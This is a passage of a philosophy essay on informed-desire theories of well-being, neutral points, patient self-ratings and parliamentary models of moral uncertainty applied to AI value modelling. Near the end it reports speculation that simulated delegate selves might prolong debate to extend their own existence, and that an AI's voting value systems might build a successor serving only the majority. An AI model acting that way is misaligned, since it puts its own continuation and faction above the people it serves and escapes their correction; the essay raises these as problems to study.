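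This rule would still rank many lives. Susan's informed selves would presumably all prefer a comfortable old age to the same old age with constant toothache, whatever order they had lived her lives in. But the rule might not rank a religious life against a secular one, which is the comparison she most wants to make. Agreement between her informed selves would not always be trustworthy either. If every way of gaining the experience changed her in the same direction, for instance by making her addicted to something, her informed selves would agree because of that shared change.

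Campbell defends an imperfect ranking in detail. He imagines an idealised self who lives all the lives with amnesia and can repeat any of them. She compares the lives in pairs, giving a life 2 points if it wins, 0 if it loses, and 1 if she cannot confidently tell the two apart. Suppose that she cannot separate X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is better than Z:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
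|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

If only X and Y were available, they would tie with 1 point each. The comparisons with Z put X ahead, because X is far enough above Z for the evaluator to notice and Y is not. Campbell argues that such a ranking would be far more reliable than the comparisons we already trust, though he does not claim that it is exact. For example, we trust someone who tastes 31 flavours of ice cream and picks her favourite, although her mood, her appetite and the previous flavour all affect her answer.

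Campbell replies to most of the earlier objections. Loeb's advisor would not get bored, because each repetition with amnesia is exactly like the first time. The idealised self can compare a sadist's delight in cruelty with a philanthropist's delight in kindness without appreciating both at the same moment, just as people compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream without fully tasting both at once. If her memory of a life is distorted, she can live it again. Campbell also argues that the problem of too many voices disappears, because any idealised selves who went through the same lives should rank them in roughly the same way.

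But they should agree only because Campbell has changed what they are judging. His idealised self reports which life felt more satisfying instead of choosing the one she prefers, and he treats this as a fact already contained in the experience. He thinks this measures how well a life goes from the inside, which he distinguishes from well-being as a whole. In one of his examples, a man's most satisfying life would be that of a serial killer, and his idealised self might well not want that life for him.

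Campbell says he changed the question to ask only about satisfaction so that the idealised self's values would not affect the result. An idealised self who has lived two equally happy lives might know that her husband was secretly unfaithful in one of them, and this would affect which life she wanted. Campbell's method therefore works well for someone who thinks felt satisfaction is what matters. A defender of preference-based accounts cannot use it to settle which life is better overall, because on those accounts the idealised selves' values determine the answer.

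### Judging a life without having lived it

Anton Tupa, in *Development and Defense of a Desire-satisfaction Conception of Well-being* (2006), rejects the claim that an advisor must take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it. He thinks she could assess it flawlessly from facts that can be stated in words, because he doubts that knowing what an experience is like is "evaluative in any important sense". On this view, Mary may learn something when she sees red, but what she learns is not yet a judgement about whether seeing red is good for her.

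The pineapple case supports Tupa up to a point. Someone who has never tasted pineapple can want to try it because she knows she would love it, even though she doesn't know how it tastes. This works because she already wants things that taste good. A lifelong atheist may know that after ten years in a convent she would find her life full of meaning, but knowing this may not make her want to go. If living there would show her something that justified her new attitude, she is missing something important now, but if it would only change her, she may already know all she needs. Tupa's view can therefore avoid the loop, but one first has to decide whether the experience would justify her new attitude or only produce it.

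Eliezer Yudkowsky has questioned whether the right judgement of a life is the one a person would make after living it. He says that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea. But he does not want an AI that works out his wishes to treat this predictable craving as a reason to give him the drug. He would prefer it to model how his *present* values judge possible future experiences, including what those values imply about acquiring new desires and having them fulfilled.

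An advisor of this kind treats the addict's craving as a fact about a possible future, without craving heroin herself. She does not have to live the lives, so she does not need amnesia. Yudkowsky admits that this moves Sobel's problem instead of solving it. The designer still has to build a model that cares about a person's future selves as the person does, without giving each impulse as much force as it would have for that person. He also did not know how such a model could have values about conscious experiences without having any itself.

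Heroin is also a favourable example for him. We can explain an addict's enthusiasm by the drug's effect on the brain, and many addicts would rather not have the craving. It is harder to say whether to discount a nun's devotion as an effect of her way of life or take it seriously as an insight. Someone who dismissed every attitude she could acquire only through experience would also have to dismiss the pleasure of an acquired taste, unless her present values gave that pleasure some weight.

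### Why idealise at all?

These difficulties raise the question of what idealising a person's desires was meant to achieve. Enoch's argument about the watch leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count actual desires, but doing so often gives the wrong answers about what is good for people. Idealised desires give better answers, but subjectivists seem to have no good reason for using them.

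According to Sobel, Enoch considers three reasons that defenders of idealised accounts might give for idealising. The first is that these accounts give the right answers, but this is not enough, because many different theories could be made to fit those answers. The second is that people already try to imagine an option more fully before they judge it, but this doesn't settle the matter, because in Enoch's view ordinary people do so believing that there are independent facts about value to discover. Third, a theorist could concede that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealised desires as an improved replacement. Enoch accepts that his argument does not defeat this proposal, and Sobel points out that many defenders of idealised accounts have had it in mind.

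Sobel's own reason, which also underlies his ice cream test, is that information makes a desire respond to the real option. On this view, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart because she falsely imagines that they are compatible does not, in a sense, want the marriage as it would really be.

He adds that nobody who wanted to rig a theory to confirm what they already believed would choose this one, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. He also rejects the idea that only a person's actual desires connect her good to her. Visitors to a town ask locals about restaurants without feeling that the resulting desires belong to someone else.

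*On the limits of idealized values* gives a similar example with a different emphasis. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot without consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in this way. Idealisation lets us say that Alfred is mistaken, because it leaves a gap between what he values now and what is valuable relative to him. This fits Sobel's answer well, since Alfred's concern was for a conscious animal and the puppy isn't one.

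Enoch was not persuaded and answered Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems to meet the challenge in cases like Alfred's and the sweetheart's, but it depends on giving the informed person what Sidgwick called a perfect forecast of her options. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide such a forecast. In a note, he recalls that he doubted in a 1994 paper that anyone could have such a forecast of every possible life, as did Velleman, Rosati and Loeb in their own papers. He leaves these objections unanswered but still considers informed desire accounts the most plausible available.

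### What an accurate forecast leaves open

Even a perfect forecast might not be enough where there is a feedback loop. Suppose two informed versions of the same woman know exactly what convent life and secular life would be like for her. They learned this in different ways, and one now prefers the convent while the other prefers secular life. Sobel's reason for trusting informed desires is that they aren't based on a false picture of the options. That is true of both versions, so although it explains why they should know the facts, it doesn't settle which of them should compare the lives.

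Donald Hubin's theory, which Sobel also discusses, suggests a solution for some cases. Hubin counts only a person's actual intrinsic desires, and uses information to find out what would satisfy them. If the woman had only ever wanted peace of mind, both informed selves could report which life would bring her more of it, whatever they now preferred. But if she is choosing between devotion and independence as ends in themselves, and does not yet know how much she cares about each, her present desires may not determine which life is better for her.

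This problem is worse for someone who thinks desires make things good. Suppose the watch's reading determined the time, and opening the case to clean it moved the hands. Cleaning the watch would then change the time instead of making the watch more accurate. Similarly, informing the woman by one route instead of another could change which life is good for her.

Someone who uses informed preferences only as evidence of value can treat the effect of experience on the judge as a possible bias. She can compare what nuns say about the convent with the accounts of women who left it, and ask how habit and company have influenced both groups.

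## Idealised selves who judge an ordinary life better ended

An evaluator whose outlook has changed may misjudge whether a life is worth living, as well as how it ranks against other lives. This is the fourth objection Sobel raised in 1994. A fully informed self would know what the actual person's best possible lives are like, and some of them might contain far more understanding and joy than the life she has. The informed self might then see her actual life as we see the prospect of living with severe mental damage after an accident. Some people say they would rather die than live like that. The informed self might likewise want the actual person to die, and if the informed self's wishes determine what is good for the actual person, death would be good for her.

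Sobel's worry is about an advisor who wants an ordinary, fairly happy life to end only because she has known better ones. This objection is compatible with death sometimes being good for a person. If a man has a few weeks to live and is in pain that no drug relieves, an advisor who wants his life to end because of the pain is responding to something in that life.

One way to tell the cases apart is to keep the life the same and change what else the advisor has experienced. If she had never known a better life, she would presumably still think the man better off dead, but she would not think this of the ordinary life. The test needs some care, because a better life can also teach her something about a worse one. A woman who has had a mild headache since childhood may assume everyone feels that way until she has a day without it. She then has good reason to think her life was worse than she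 had supposed, because she has learned something about that life rather than merely contrasted it with a better one.

### How the neutral point moves

Some invented numbers show how the contrast works. A life's level is how good it is for the person living it, and an advisor's neutral point is the level at which she judges a life neither worth living nor worth ending. She scores a life by subtracting her neutral point from its level. If her neutral point is 0, she scores a life at level 20 as +20 and judges it worth living. Now suppose she experiences lives at level 100, and this raises her neutral point to 50. She then scores the same life as −30 and judges it worth ending, though nothing in it has changed.

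Her ranking of the lives has not changed either. The life at 100 now scores +50, still 80 more than the other. The shift affects only how the lives compare with death, so a theorist who checked only how the advisor compared one life with another would not notice it.

That comparison also depends on where she puts death. If death was originally at 0 and she measures it from her new neutral point too, it is now at −50, and a life at −30 is still better. She judges death better only if she lowers the life by 50 but leaves death at 0. This mistake is easy to make because death contains no experiences and so seems neither good nor bad, which makes it natural to put it at the neutral point, wherever that is.

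If this is all that has happened, the advisor has confused a disappointing life with one that is worse than nothing. A music critic who has heard the best orchestras may call a school concert poor without preferring silence, but another critic's ear may have become so sensitive that he would prefer it. The advisor may likewise have come to prefer no experience at all to the experience of an ordinary life. In that case she has not made that mistake, and a preference-based account needs some other reason to disregard what she wants.

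### Which neutral point has authority

To judge the life at 20, the advisor needs only an accurate idea of it. The case for using her neutral point is that she knows more than the actual person, but her acquaintance with lives at 100 may add nothing to that idea. Sobel later defended idealisation on the ground that information makes a desire respond to the option as it really is. This gives the advisor a reason to learn how the life feels to someone who has never known anything better, but it gives no reason to count her own disappointment, which is not part of that life.

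Using the actual person's neutral point also keeps the connection between her good and what she cares about, which Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds undeniably attractive. If she is glad to be alive, and would remain so with accurate information about her own life, a verdict based on someone else's disappointment seems to lose that connection. Murphy (1999) compares Sobel's general complaint about full information to some critics' older complaint that Rawls's imagined choosers seemed too detached from the circumstances that make choice possible. An advisor who finds every ordinary day disappointing is detached in this way.

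However, an actual person's neutral point can be distorted too. Suppose a prisoner's life is at −20, but he has known only worse, so his neutral point has fallen to −50. He therefore rates his life at +30. If his own neutral point determines whether his life is worth living, it is well worth living, and his gaolers could keep it that way by keeping him from learning of anything better. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again. A theorist who rejects the advisor's neutral point because a contrast produced it has the same reason to reject the prisoner's.

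One might look for a neutral point that doesn't depend on a contrast. For example, a stretch of life might be neutral if living through it is no better or worse than spending the same time in dreamless sleep. This test works fairly well for pain and pleasure, but it is harder to apply to a woman who cares more about finishing her novel than about how she feels while writing it, because sleep would also keep her from working on the novel. A theorist could instead fix the neutral point before the advisor has any of these experiences, but would then have to defend the choice of that point.

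### Advice for the person as she is

Railton's formula seems to offer a direct reply. His advisor says what she would want her actual self to want in her actual situation. The actual self has never lived at 100, so she does not feel the loss that the advisor would feel in her place. An advisor who keeps this in mind should set aside her own reaction.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that what one person wants for another may reflect only the first person's goals. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this does not show that cleaning it would be good for the neighbour. If an informed self wanted leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, we would suspect her of spite. So the informed self needs a standard for adjusting her wishes to suit her actual self, and full information does not supply one.

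Requiring the advisor to be benevolent is an obvious remedy, but it makes the theory circular. As Shemmer notes, benevolence towards someone means aiming at her well-being, which the theory was meant to define. A benevolent advisor would ignore her own disappointment only if she already knew that the ordinary life was good for the person living it. This circularity matters less to someone who uses the advisor's wishes only as evidence of well-being.

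Shemmer therefore tries a requirement that does not mention well-being. The advisor may want her actual self to have a desire only if it would be rational for the actual self to adopt it on learning of the advisor's wish. There must be a justification that the actual self, or someone she has good reason to trust, could understand. It must also start from goals she already has, or from goals she ought to have, given the ones she has. If she is about to drink petrol she has mistaken for gin, the justification is easy to give, because she wants to stay alive.

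In Sobel's case, this requirement rules out most advice to die. An advisor who says that she has lived far better lives and can no longer bear the thought of this one is only reporting how those experiences affected her. This gives a contented woman no reason, in terms of her own goals, to want her life to end. Railton's formula makes the advice even stranger, since the advisor would have to want the woman to *want* to die. Shemmer thinks it unreasonable for an advisor to want an unexplained break in someone's psychology, and a sudden wish for death in a happy person would be an extreme example. The man in unrelievable pain is different, because he already wants the pain to stop.

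This version of the reply keeps the shift from affecting the verdict, but the same requirement excludes a lot of good advice. In another of Shemmer's examples, a person has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and her informed self has found that vanilla is wonderful. The informed self cannot justify wanting her to want vanilla unless it serves a goal she already has. One might answer that she has always wanted pleasure, but Shemmer objects that desire theorists hoped to explain pleasure and well-being in terms of desire, so they cannot rely on pleasure here. He concludes that the only workable reading of Railton's theory conflicts with our ordinary idea of well-being. A theorist willing to treat pleasure as a goal like any other can avoid that conclusion, and can then also say that the ordinary life has plenty of pleasure.

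### Judging outcomes instead of losses

Yudkowsky suspected that Sobel's objection comes from how people judge gains and losses. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people tend to evaluate an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference level, and a loss typically weighs about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain.

Suppose again that a life is at 20, and that losses count double. To an advisor whose reference level is 100, the life is a loss of 80, which counts as −160. If the life rose to 60, it would still be a loss of 40 to the advisor and count as −80. To the person living it, who started from 20, the same change is a gain of 40. The advisor can tell that the life has improved, but will see it as bad until it reaches 100.

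Yudkowsky's remedy is to convert such judgements into judgements of outcomes before asking for any advice. The evaluator would assign a value to each life the person could have, regardless of the life it had known itself. It would also have an accurate model of the person, so it would predict her delight at going from 20 to 60 rather than expect her to react as it would. He adds that the remedy is not special pleading. Judgements based on reference levels are already inconsistent, and experimenters can use them to lead people into circular preferences, so anyone who wants consistent values from a human being has to convert them anyway.

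If a reference level caused the death verdict, this removes the cause. But consistency alone does not rule the verdict out. Suppose the converted evaluator has to choose between a life at 20 for certain and a gamble that gives a life at 100 with probability *p* and death otherwise. If it is indifferent when *p* is 0.2, it places the life at 20 a fifth of the way from death to the life at 100, which matches the original numbers. If it is indifferent when *p* is 0.05, it values the life at 20 much less, but still more than death. An evaluator that preferred death to the life at 20 could also be consistent. Somebody therefore has to decide which attitude to death the conversion should preserve, which raises the question of authority again.

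Not every judgement that refers to a better life is a bias, either. A scientist with failing memory may think that a life without her work would be a poor one *for her*, because she has always cared about understanding things. She may think this even if she knows that she would be cheerful and would not miss the work. If we treat her judgement as a mere reaction to loss and adjust for it, we discard one of the values that the account was supposed to respect. We would still have to decide how much weight that value should have once she no longer holds it, a problem that also arises with advance directives about medical care.

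### Recommending improvement, or a calmer advisor

Another reply is that an advisor who found the ordinary life so poor would recommend raising the person to the advisor's level instead of ending the person's life. The reply assumes that this must be possible if an idealised self has been produced at all. But philosophers only ask what the advisor would want if she existed, so nobody has to produce her. Even if a machine could model such a self accurately, it would not follow that anyone could turn a living person into her.

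This reply leaves the neutral point at 50 and has the advisor recommend a better option instead. If improvement is impossible, the advisor still scores the person's life at −30 and recommends death. Partial improvement may not be enough either, since a doctor who raised her life from 20 to 45 would still leave it at −5 on the advisor's scale. The reply also assumes that the person would welcome the change, but she may not want to become someone who finds her friends' lives unbearable.

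Those who think the objection attributes human reactions to an ideal being can stipulate that the advisor feels no revulsion at a humbler life, just as they can stipulate that she stays sane. This removes the shift, but a theorist who rules out reactions only because they lead to unwelcome verdicts is relying on an independent idea of what is good for the person.

Sobel's account of why we idealise offers a better reason to remove the advisor's disappointment. If it stops her from appreciating how the ordinary life feels from within, it distorts her judgement as toothpaste distorts the taste of food, and the theorist may remove it for the sake of accuracy. But this reason does not apply if she appreciates the life perfectly and still prefers death because she now cares only about heights of experience that the actual person will never reach. The theorist could insist that she keep the values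 she had before the idealisation, but this gives up the idea that full information might show her what is worth caring about.

A machine that only models a person's values need not feel disappointment, so its designers have less need to worry about revulsion, though they would still have to check that the model had not learned to imitate it. Even a procedure that can tolerate some inaccuracy could hardly tolerate a mistaken verdict that someone should die, because nobody could correct the mistake after acting on it.

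### How patients and outsiders rate the same lives

No one has lived at 100 in the sense of the example, but healthy people often judge the lives of people who are ill or disabled, and they tend to rate those lives lower than the people living them do. In a 1978 survey by David Sackett and George Torrance, which used a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, members of the public gave life on dialysis an average score of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56. The researchers used a *time trade-off*, in which respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with the condition. Someone who considers 5 healthy years as good as 10 years on dialysis gives dialysis a score of 0.5.

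Both averages are above zero, so neither group on the whole thought dialysis worse than death. The result is evidence that people judging from different positions value the same life differently, but it falls well short of the reversal that Sobel describes. In a time trade-off, people compare whole outcomes, including death, and the two groups still disagreed. Yudkowsky's remedy of asking about outcomes may therefore not be enough to remove the influence of the position people judge from.

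Researchers dispute why the gap exists. Patients may *adapt*, so that their lives really do improve over time. Outsiders may make a *forecasting error*, for instance by thinking only of what the illness takes away and forgetting that people get used to things. Or patients may *use the scale differently*, so that a patient who calls her life "good" means good for someone as ill as she is. The first two explanations are compatible, since outsiders may fail to forecast adaptation. If the third is right, the gap might be partly an illusion.

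Some evidence suggests that people do change how they use such scales. In *What Is Perfect Health to an 85-Year-Old?* (2005), Peter Ubel and colleagues asked older Americans to rate their own health, varying how they described the top of the scale. People gave lower ratings when the top was perfect health for a 20-year-old than when it was perfect health for someone their own age, though the comparison did not make their health any worse. This resembles the shift in the advisor's reading, although these people were following the wording of a question and had not become less satisfied with their lives.

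Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid the problem in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people, and for a week the devices prompted both groups to report their current mood. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, and healthy people who predicted the mood of dialysis patients expected it to be worse than it was. This supports both adaptation and a forecasting error. However, a sample this small could miss a modest difference. Patients might also use even a mood scale differently, though a report of how one feels now leaves less room for that than a judgement of one's whole life. Mood is also only part of what people care about, so patients who feel as cheerful as anyone else may still have good reason to want a transplant.

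Healthy outsiders differ from Sobel's advisor because they have never lived the life they are judging. People who have recovered from a condition are a closer match. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients gave life with a colostomy lower utility ratings than the current patients did. So someone who has lived with a condition may still judge it differently from people who are living with it now.

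That title is rightly phrased as a question, because misremembering is only one possible explanation. Former patients may rate the condition lower than current patients do because they remember it as worse than it was, or because the contrast with their recovered lives has lowered their opinion of it. But they may also see something that current patients have stopped noticing. The gap could even arise without any change of outlook, if the people who minded their colostomies most were keener to have them reversed. The contrast could still affect an ideal advisor with perfect memory.

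Some people have moved in the other direction, from an ordinary life to one that outsiders find terrible to imagine. In locked-in syndrome, a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed, and typically communicates by moving the eyes. *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients*, by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011), reports the results of a questionnaire sent to 168 members of a French association for people with the condition. Of the 91 who replied, 65 gave usable ratings of their quality of life, on a scale from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their lives) to +5 (as good as the best period before the syndrome). Forty-seven described themselves as happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 as unhappy, with a median of −4. People who had lived with the condition for longer tended to be happier. Seven per cent of respondents said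 they wished for euthanasia.

Nearly half of those invited did not reply, and the unhappiest may have been less likely to answer, so the true proportion of happy people could be lower. The scale's zero is also the midpoint between a person's best and worst times, which need not be the point at which life stops being worth living. Even so, most respondents rated their present lives positively, although they had known much less restricted lives and the questionnaire reminded them of their best period. Knowing a better life therefore need not make a person judge a more limited one worth ending, at least after time to adapt. Sobel's advisor does not get that time, because she never goes back to live the ordinary life.

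More than half of the respondents also said that they would not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped. Some may have expected to decline further, or been content to let their lives end naturally. A person can be glad of her life without wanting doctors to prolong it, so an advisor cannot infer everything she wants about its end even from her own rating of it, whatever the scale.

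## Parliaments of possible selves

Sobel's advisor faces a problem because one mind has to take in every life the person could lead. A theorist could instead divide the work among many minds, each of which has lived only one of those lives, and let them vote.

The idea of an imagined parliament comes from a different problem, how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009), in the blog post *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that someone in this position imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and she acts on the result. Suppose she gives 90 per cent to moral egoism, on which she should look after only her own interests, and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, on which she should do whatever adds most to total happiness. The utilitarian delegates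 can give way on most issues in return for support on the few that matter most to them. She might then live selfishly but give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

If the majority always wins, ninety delegates have no need to bargain with ten. Bostrom therefore supposes that the delegates believe an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom, who worked on the idea with Toby Ord, called the parliament a metaphor that was "a bit under-determined".

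### From theories to selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson replace the theories with versions of one person. Their model of Personal CEV has three steps:

1. Simulate several versions of the person, starting from different times in her life and following different paths of development.
2. Appoint some of these selves to a parliament.
3. Let them vote on the choices to be made and trade with one another.

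One of Susan's delegates might start as Susan at 20 and spend ten years in a convent, while another might start as Susan at 50 and spend ten years practising law.

Muehlhauser and Williamson claim that this model avoids three of Sobel's four objections. The delegates can combine their many voices by voting and trading. No delegate has to live more than one life, so the two objections to amnesia do not arise. They concede that the fourth objection plausibly still applies, since delegates who have known far better lives might vote to end an ordinary one.

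They also concede that no delegate will have the experience to compare her own life with all the others. This concession matters more if, as Sobel claims, some lives can be judged only by living them. The nun has to guess what a lawyer's life is like, and the lawyer has to guess about the nun's. If each favours the life she knows, the result will depend on how many delegates come from each life.

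### A majority against every life

Suppose the parliament has one delegate from each life in Bykvist's three-life profile, and they vote on two lives at a time:

| Vote | For the first life | For the second life | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 against w2 | w1 and w2 delegates | w3 delegate | w1 |
| w2 against w3 | w2 and w3 delegates | w1 delegate | w2 |
| w3 against w1 | w3 and w1 delegates | w2 delegate | w3 |

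Whichever life the parliament chooses, two of the three delegates would prefer another. Voting on all three lives at once produces a tie, because each delegate has a different favourite.

This is Condorcet's paradox, a standard problem in voting theory. Newberry and Ord (2021) gave the first formal account of Bostrom's idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They show that the paradox can also arise between moral theories, and they call it a major theoretical defect.

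Strictly speaking, the cycle is a disagreement rather than a feedback loop, because voting does not change any delegate's preferences. The parliament gives each set of preferences to a separate delegate, which keeps each set fixed and lets the woman consult all of them before she moves. But the preferences form a circle, so consulting them together does not show her where to stop.

### Ways to end the cycle

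A *fixed agenda* would end it. The parliament could vote on two of the lives, drop the loser, and put the winner against the third:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 against w2 | w1 | w1 against w3 | w3 |
| w2 against w3 | w2 | w2 against w1 | w1 |
| w3 against w1 | w3 | w3 against w2 | w2 |

Whichever life is held back until the second vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. Bostrom admitted that he had no rule for setting the agenda. His comment is quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong thread whose contributors tried to make his model precise. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions largely to common sense.

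A *random choice* would also end it. Newberry and Ord favour the kind of lottery that Bostrom described, which they call *proportional chances voting*. Here each life would have a one in three chance. Suppose each delegate gives 3 to her favourite life, 2 to her own and 1 to the remaining one. The lottery is then worth 2 to each of them, which is fair. But if the draw selects w1, two delegates will still prefer w3, so somebody has to forbid another vote. The draw also gives no reason to think w1 is better for the woman than the other two. Like Bostrom, Newberry and Ord would in fact count the votes instead of holding the lottery, but in this case that produces a tie.

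*Bargaining* is more promising. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates negotiate before they vote. They can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent confidence in a view on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She divides the rest between a view that also counts pigs but not clams (30 per cent), a view that counts all animals (10 per cent) and an absolute ban on pork (20 per cent). Few delegates would choose the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, while most strongly object to the pie and some to the clams. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry.

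Trading votes works best when the parliament has many separate issues to decide. A contributor to the LessWrong thread notes that a single choice between two options leaves no room for negotiation, and a choice between whole lives has a similar problem. Each life already includes the person's work, home and friends, so the delegates have nothing else to trade, though they can look for another life to consider.

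Suppose the delegates find a fourth life, w4, that each of them values at 2.5. All three prefer it to the lottery, and it beats each of the original lives by 2 to 1. For instance, the w1 and w3 delegates prefer it to w1, while the w2 delegate, whose favourite is w1, does not. This ends the cycle without anyone rigging the agenda. However, living w4 would give the woman new preferences that no delegate yet represents. If a w4 delegate joined the parliament and preferred w1 to w4, the vote between those two lives would be tied at 2 to 2.

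### What happens without an agreement

Bargainers also need to know what they will get if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this the *disagreement point*. They use a formula adapted from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the outcome with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u is the value of the outcome to a delegation, d is the value of the disagreement point to it, and p is its share of the seats. No delegation may end up worse off than at the disagreement point. If disagreement leaves each of the three delegates with her worst result, worth 1, each of the original lives scores 0, because it is one delegate's worst result. The equal lottery scores 1, and the compromise life w4 scores 1.5.

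Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that nothing clearly determines the disagreement point when the bargainers are moral theories. They consider giving each theory its worst available result, letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and having the agent do nothing. The same uncertainty arises when the bargainers are possible selves. Suppose the woman in the marriage case does nothing unless the delegates agree. If she is single, her married selves, who prefer being single, will veto marriage. If she is married, her single selves, who prefer being married, will veto a divorce. Bargaining stops her from alternating between the two lives, but only by keeping her in the one she started with, even though neither is self-endorsing.

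The result can also depend on how much the delegates decide at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is equally confident in two theories and must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. One theory gives most weight to where the money goes, and the other to not killing. If she treats the decisions separately, under the formula she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, each theory can prevail on the issue to which it gives more weight. The outcome then scores 9 on both theories' scales, where 10 is the best possible.

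Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how much a parliament should decide at once. Separate small decisions can add up to a plan that every delegate likes less than some other plan, but a single decision about everything is too complicated to give practical guidance. A parliament that votes on whole lives takes the second option, and the complexity may be tolerable for a powerful machine but not for a woman deciding whether to marry.

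### Who gets a seat

Bostrom assigns seats by probability, which also protects his model against double counting. Newberry and Ord point out that it makes no difference whether utilitarianism has ninety delegates or ten versions of it have nine each. Possible selves, however, do not come with probabilities of being correct. If every simulated life gets one seat, ten legal careers that differ only in the name of the firm will outvote life in the convent by ten to one.

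Muehlhauser and Williamson also worry that choosing delegates at random might lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane. The designer could exclude insane delegates, but would then need a standard of sanity. That standard is easy to apply to a delegate who thinks her neighbours are made of glass, but harder with a nun whom the atheist delegate considers deluded. The more delegates the designer excludes for poor judgement, the more the verdict depends on the designer's own view of what is worth wanting.

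One might assign seats by how likely the person is to live each life, which is the nearest equivalent to Bostrom's rule. But deciding to live a certain life makes that life more likely, so the decision can change who votes on it. Suppose that, out of 100 seats, 60 go to selves who would live the provisionally chosen life and 40 to selves who would live the other one, and the parliament then votes again.

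| Case | Provisional decision | The 60 vote for | The 40 vote for | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Marry | Single life | Marriage | Stay single |
| Marriage | Stay single | Marriage | Single life | Marry |
| Career | Oxford | Oxford | Sweden | Oxford |
| Career | Sweden | Sweden | Oxford | Sweden |

In the marriage case each vote reverses the last, while in the career case the parliament confirms whatever it had provisionally chosen. Unlike the three-life cycle, this is a feedback loop, because the verdict changes the parliament's membership, and so the preferences behind the next verdict, even though no delegate changes her mind. If the provisionally chosen life brought only 40 seats instead of 60, the marriage decision would be stable and the philosopher would alternate between Oxford and Sweden.

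Fixing the seats beforehand removes this loop, but then whoever assigns the seats decides the outcome. A parliament of 60 married selves and 40 single ones would always vote for single life, and reversing the numbers would make it always vote for marriage.

### Whom the delegates serve

A possible self may have interests of her own, unlike a delegate for utilitarianism, who wants only what utilitarianism recommends. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post suggested that simulated selves might drag out the debate to prolong their own existence, or argue for whichever life would make the original person most like them. They might even decide that they didn't care about the original person and vote for whatever would be amusing to watch.

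Designers could presumably forbid the first and third of these. The second is harder to detect, because a nun who votes for the convent may sincerely believe it would be good for the original person. We could ask whether she would still recommend it if the person would be just as content there without coming to share a nun's outlook. If she says no, she may only want there to be another nun. But she may instead think the outlook is what makes the life worth living, which would be a respectable reason for her vote.

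Delegates who prefer their own kind become more dangerous if their votes can affect later parliaments. A contributor to the LessWrong thread describes an AI that takes its values from several value systems that vote, and that is about to build a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that represents only that majority. The contributor reports that participants in two workshops in Boston found no voting system that reliably prevented this, and that a special rule for building successors would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes. Choosing a way of life is rather like building a successor, because the person the woman becomes in the convent will make her later decisions.

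### What a vote leaves out

Voting seems to avoid the comparisons of strength that Bykvist's diagonal rule needs. Newberry and Ord see a similar advantage in their own approach. A theory's power depends only on its number of delegates, so a theory cannot get its way on everything by treating every decision as enormously important. Similarly, multiplying all of one delegate's values by three does not change the outcome that Nash's formula selects. Its choice depends on how strong each of her preferences is relative to her others, but not relative to anyone else's.

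A critic can answer that this only hides the comparison. Giving every possible self one vote treats a mild preference in one as equal to a desperate preference in another, and that is itself a decision about how much each should count. One contributor to the thread gives the example of a single choice in which A is vastly worse than B according to one theory, but a tiny bit better according to a slightly more probable theory. The parliament chooses A, which the contributor thinks is a bad result.

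Bykvist's Case 5, in which one self would detest its life and the other would love its life, is worse for the parliament. Each delegate is indifferent between the two lives, so neither has a reason to vote or bargain for the loved one. The difference between the two selves' attitudes to their own lives does not appear in either delegate's ranking.

Muehlhauser and Williamson can reply that their parliament is only a means of finding out what is good for a person. They think they would know more about what they valued if they knew its outcome. This reply is plausible where the delegates agree. If selves from many different lives all vote against chronic pain, their agreement is good evidence, whatever scale one uses for the strength of their preferences. The reply is weaker for Case 5, where the method ignores a kind of evidence that seems relevant, and adding more delegates of the same two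 kinds would not correct the mistake.

Treating the parliament as a source of evidence does have an advantage when the votes go in a circle, because an investigator can report that the method gave no stable answer and leave the choice alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Yudkowsky's proposal, similarly recommends that an AI not interfere where people's extrapolated wishes do not cohere, as with pizza toppings.

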